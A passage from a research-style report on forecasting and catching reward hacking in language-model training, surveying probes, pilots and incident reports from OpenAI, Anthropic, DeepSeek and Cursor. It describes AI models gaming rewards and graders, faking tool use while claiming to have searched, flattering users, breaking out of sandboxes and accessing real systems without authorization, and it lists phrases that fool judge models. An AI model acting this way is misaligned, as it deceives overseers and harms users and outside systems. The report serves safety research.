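Newer methods may give better estimates. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) search for changes to the model's weights that make a rare event common, then sample from the altered model. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared their results with independent estimates of each event's probability. EleutherAI had no independent estimates for its rarest exploits, so it couldn't tell how far off its own were. Another method, from *Estimating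 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), steers the model toward harmful responses and corrects the estimates for the steering.

Some exploits are rare overall because they work on only a few prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that might suit them. The method measures how likely a behavior is on each prompt in a small set, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the risk over many more prompts. However, to reduce sampling, it uses the probability of one fixed piece of text instead of the behavior's probability. When EleutherAI tried a similar shortcut, scoring example exploits by how likely the model was to write them, its predictions were no better than chance.

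Even a perfect estimate of an exploit's rate would apply only to the policy it was measured on. As explained earlier, ordinary training can raise that rate without ever rewarding the exploit.

### Testing whether the policy understands the hack

The probe Beigi and colleagues used avoids some of these problems because it scores the policy's output about finished hacks and doesn't require the policy to produce any hacks itself.

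The three abilities behind the score appeared one after another. Around step 27, the model began to judge whether a solution was correct. It began to predict whether the tests would accept a solution around step 47, and to explain how an exploit worked around step 103. Sustained hacking began around step 164. A score of 0.15 meant that hacking was more than 60 steps away, 0.35 meant about 40 steps, and 0.55 meant about 20. Beigi and colleagues took these lead times from the same runs that showed the pattern, so the lead times still need to be tested on new runs.

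The score also rises late, which limits its use in a pilot. A pilot that stopped at step 100 would have ended just before the model could explain the exploits, and the score didn't pass 0.35 until about three quarters of the way to sustained hacking. Using a small policy doesn't solve this, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training with a score of only 0.10. The probe is more useful for checking a pilot that looks clean. If hacking is below 5% but the score is already high, the developer should keep training the pilot before trusting it.

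The probe can also help predict which exploit comes next. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking and closed two of the three loopholes available to it. Within 60 steps, the remaining loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks, whichever one it was. The model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more. But the researchers had to know all three loopholes to ask about them.

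A warning threshold set for one model may not work for another. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 0.82 and hacked 48% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety training reduced the Llama model's hacking but not its understanding of the tests.

Checking the policy's reasoning for talk of cheating would probably give less warning, because the reasoning may present early hacks as legitimate solutions. The model's reasoning treated the sample hacks as correct solutions 82% of the time at step 40, but only 14% of the time by step 200. EleutherAI's early exploits, most of which seemed accidental, fit this pattern.

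Beigi and colleagues found signals of all three abilities in the policy's internal activations a few steps before the abilities showed in its probe answers. However, they built their detectors from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, so a developer would need an earlier hacked run to build them. Wu and Tang built a detector for shortcut-taking from the untrained policy, using 60 pairs of ordinary sentences unrelated to code, so a developer could have it ready before training. It separated hacks from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97. But its average score rose along with the hacking rate rather than clearly ahead of it, so it works better for detecting hacking during the full run than for predicting it from a pilot.

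## Reports from production training and released models

Developers rarely publish what they tested before a training run. Most public evidence from production comes from reports written after something went wrong. These reports often describe tests of the finished model but not pilots of the reward. Their advantage over the experiments is that the flaws they describe mostly arose by accident, in systems that people used.

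### A reward that favored goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and did so more often with each generation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested this reward before training.

Finding the cause took two investigations. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, but this didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Use rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin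 mentions. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

OpenAI then compared training responses with and without creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with creature words. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

This comparison needs only the reward and some responses, so OpenAI could have made it before the full run, but it would have had to know to check for goblins. A developer could instead compare the frequency of every word in high-scoring and low-scoring responses, but testing 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 500 by chance. A reward for playful language should also favor some unusual words, so even a reviewer who saw "goblin" on the list might have approved it.

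The habit became a bigger problem when it spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A short training run could have revealed this, but only with a lot of sampling. If a model mentions goblins in one response in 10,000 and training raises that rate by 175%, a developer would need roughly 100,000 samples from before training and as many from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

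A pilot on one model would also have missed the habit's growth from one generation to the next. OpenAI found many references to goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and it believes that reusing model-written responses as training data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so a developer who knew to count goblins would still have started with an incomplete list.

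### Changes that looked good separately

A GPT-4o update in April 2025 had more serious effects. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests of the finished model but doesn't say whether OpenAI piloted the combined reward. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

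The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than an honest one, and each of two new signals scores it 0.6 points higher. If the developer averages the primary signal with either new one, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points lower than the honest one. If the developer averages all three, it scores about 0.07 points higher. The reward would therefore discourage flattery in separate pilots of each new signal, but encourage it in a full run that used both.

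A static probe of the combined reward, using flattering versions of honest replies, could probably have caught this. Unlike the goblins, sycophancy was a known risk, so testers could have looked for it specifically.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used as a reward in training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it will score better in both training and the test.

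The testers were right to be uneasy, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when the metrics look good. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a research run that collapsed. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 prompts, drawing four responses to each, with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all the responses.

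The paper doesn't mention any probes of the judge before this run. Afterwards, the researchers submitted ten empty answers, such as a colon or the word "Solution", to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of the questions, depending on the set. At the 67% rate, testing that answer on just five questions would have had less than a 1% chance of missing the flaw.

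However, the judges would have looked reliable on an ordinary accuracy test. The table compares their accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of graded answers, with how often they accepted the ten empty answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Multi-sub RM (7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for grading) | 95.0% | 1.1% |
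| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1% | 12.6% |

A developer who chose between the two Qwen judges by accuracy would have picked the one that accepts five times as many empty answers. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a full answer 54% of the time. This weakness also matters because researchers often use GPT-4o as the gold reward.

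The judge's acceptance rates alone don't explain why the policy settled on "Thought Process:". Averaged over the five sets, the judge accepted "Solution" slightly more often (82% compared with 79%), but that word isn't on the published list of the trained policy's common responses. This would be expected if exposure determines which exploit takes over, though the researchers didn't measure how often the starting policy wrote either phrase. Both can begin an ordinary answer, so the policy only had to learn to stop early.

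The researchers also used the known exploits to find new ones. They searched 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar to three of the empty answers, and tested six of the results on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the grade-school problems. A developer can therefore expand a short list of exploits with little effort, but this search is unlikely to find exploits unlike those already on the list.

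### DeepSeek's limits on learned rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek changed its training plans because of reward hacking. DeepSeek had observed that policies can hack learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, so it graded math, code and logic problems with rules and software tests instead. It did use learned reward models for general requests, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage. According to the paper, more steps with this kind of reward may lead to hacking. In one of its plots, the policy gets worse at competitive programming as reward from the helpfulness model rises.

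DeepSeek had guarded this reward model against length and position bias. In its training data, preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths, and another model judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. A probe for length bias might therefore have found none, yet the policy still learned to exploit the reward model. The paper doesn't identify the flaw it exploited.

DeepSeek did run pilots with a 30-billion-parameter model, and found the results promising enough to scale up to 660 billion. The paper doesn't say whether these pilots used learned rewards or checked for hacking, or which run produced the plot. If the plot came from an earlier trial, then a pilot gave useful warning, because DeepSeek saw the hacking and shortened that part of the final run.

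The step limit probably did more to prevent hacking than the KL penalty, whose coefficient was only 0.001 in the first stage. The final stage kept most of the same settings. By the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, an exploit that starts at one response in 100,000 would need to score only about 0.012 reward points higher than other responses to make up half of all outputs. But choosing a step limit requires knowing roughly when hacking starts, which can vary a lot between runs with the same settings.

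DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only with rule-based rewards, avoiding learned ones, but the model still had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. As mentioned earlier, its rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for its sibling DeepSeek-V3. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

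Reinforcement learning may not be why R1-Zero exploits more than V3, because the models' whole post-training differs. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while V3's post-training focused on supervised fine-tuning. The cause could instead be that R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning. Testing R1, which had both kinds of training, would have helped separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and neither used any exploits on the standard tasks.

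The exact figures are also hard to interpret. V3's published rates for the four families range from 0.4% to 0.8%, but with the stated sample sizes, a single exploit in a family would give a rate of at least 1%. The benchmark uses its own tasks, so it can't show whether R1-Zero hacked the rewards it trained on.

### Hacks that Anthropic noticed during training

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in the production run. It then began building tools to monitor what models learn. These eventually included an automated review of every training environment (a task together with its tools and grader) before and during each run.

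In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two undesirable habits in a later model, Mythos Preview. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint without these habits.

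Anthropic doesn't say whether its review before the run covered these environments, or what the review found. A static probe that added caveats to good answers could probably have caught the disclaimers. The notes to the reviewer would have been harder to catch, because some prompts did mention a reviewer and the notes would have looked normal in a pilot on those tasks. As with the goblins, the developer would have had to train on some tasks and look for the habit in others.

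By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. If 10% of environments are faulty, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty environment. A small pilot could therefore easily have revealed a problem, but finding all the faulty environments required checking every one.

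Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so the flagged environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This suggests that false alarms may do further harm by making reviewers less likely to believe the next warning.

### Faults outside the reward model

Some exploits don't involve fooling the reward model. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on interactions with real users. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose, because those examples were left out of training.

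Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1 point. If the policy solves a task 20% of the time, an honest attempt averages −0.6 points, while a discarded attempt scores 0. Probing the reward model can't reveal this exploit, because the broken responses never reach it. A short run with the real data pipeline could reveal it if the developer tracked the share of invalid calls.

Cursor argues that hacks are less likely to go unnoticed in this kind of training, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark and each attempted hack serves as a bug report. That is plausible for broken tool calls, but user reactions wouldn't have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

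According to a passage from OpenAI quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug in GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at deployment. Tests built entirely from conversations with the previous model, GPT-5, revealed the behavior, so old prompts can expose a new exploit, but such tests require the trained model and can't replace a pilot before the run. OpenAI later included the behavior in its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

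Misconfiguration can also change what a run trains on. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real reasons. A correctly configured pilot would not have shown the effect of this error.

### How much harm a missed hack can do

To see what could happen without its protections, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked in real runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse in the cybersecurity simulations than the same model before this training and several public Claude models. This is close to a worst case because all 80 environments were hackable, so the result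 doesn't show how much harm a few missed environments would do in an otherwise sound mix.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found that models that learned to hack production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. But the researchers had first told the models about the hacks, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have found those hacks on their own.

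In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models, two from Olmo 3 and two from GPT-OSS. They used programming contest problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. When information about the loopholes came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

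Before reinforcement learning, the documents had mostly not made the models more likely to hack, so sampling the starting policies would have given little warning about the Olmo models. The clean GPT-OSS runs would have been misleading because both models learned to hack when the researchers combined the documents with the prompt. GPT-OSS 20B had also exploited graders readily in EleutherAI's experiments, so a clean result in one setup is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

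Even a perfect forecast of hacking would not have predicted how misaligned the models became. In a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, one Olmo 7B run trained on the documents did so 65% of the time, while another that differed only in its random seed did so 39% of the time. With both the documents and the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack, but its overall misalignment score fell. Golechha and colleagues have no firm explanation for the inconsistency.

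Tests of a finished model can also miss harmful behavior. In 2026, a configuration error left four Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity exercises, and they gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks found no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. At that rate, two trials would have had about a 96% chance of revealing the behavior.

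These incidents weren't hacks of a training reward, and Anthropic found no single cause in training. But as in the GPT-4o case, finding them required the right test scenario rather than a larger sample.

Longer training may also make test results harder to trust. OpenAI found that in some reinforcement learning runs, o3 and later models reasoned more about how tasks were graded as training progressed. A model from a short pilot might therefore behave more naturally in tests than the model from the full run.

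### Why these cases give no miss rate

Developers write reports about failures, so they usually publish nothing when a pilot exposes a flaw and they repair it. The cases here prove that flaws get past the checks of well-resourced labs, but we can't estimate how often this happens from the number of cases.

Public reports of hacked runs can't be used on their own to work out how often pilots miss serious flaws, because they leave out the flaws that pilots caught. Suppose one developer's pilots catch 95 of 100 serious flaws, another's catch 5 of 10, and each missed flaw leads to one hacked run and one published report. Both developers would publish five reports, although the first developer's pilots missed 5% of the flaws and the second's missed 50%.

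False alarms leave even less evidence, because a developer who fixes a flagged reward never finds out whether the policy would have exploited it unless someone runs the full training with the flaw left in. That is practical in an experiment with a small model but hard to justify in production.

Some flaws that pilots miss also go unreported. Users could see the goblins and the flattery, which gave OpenAI a reason to explain them. An exploit that makes a model's code slightly worse might escape notice, and a company that notices it may not disclose it. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate the share of flaws that pilots miss.

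The pilots look better in hindsight than they would have been. A probe with five questions is enough once the developer knows that "Thought process:" fools a judge. Before that, the developer would have had to include the phrase in a list of candidates without knowing that it mattered, and it is unclear from the reports how long the list would have needed to be.

Anthropic's environment review comes closest to providing a denominator, because it covered the whole production mix. However, the figure of more than 10% combines hackable environments with broken and misconfigured ones, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these environments a policy had exploited. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of environments that passed the review but were hacked anyway.
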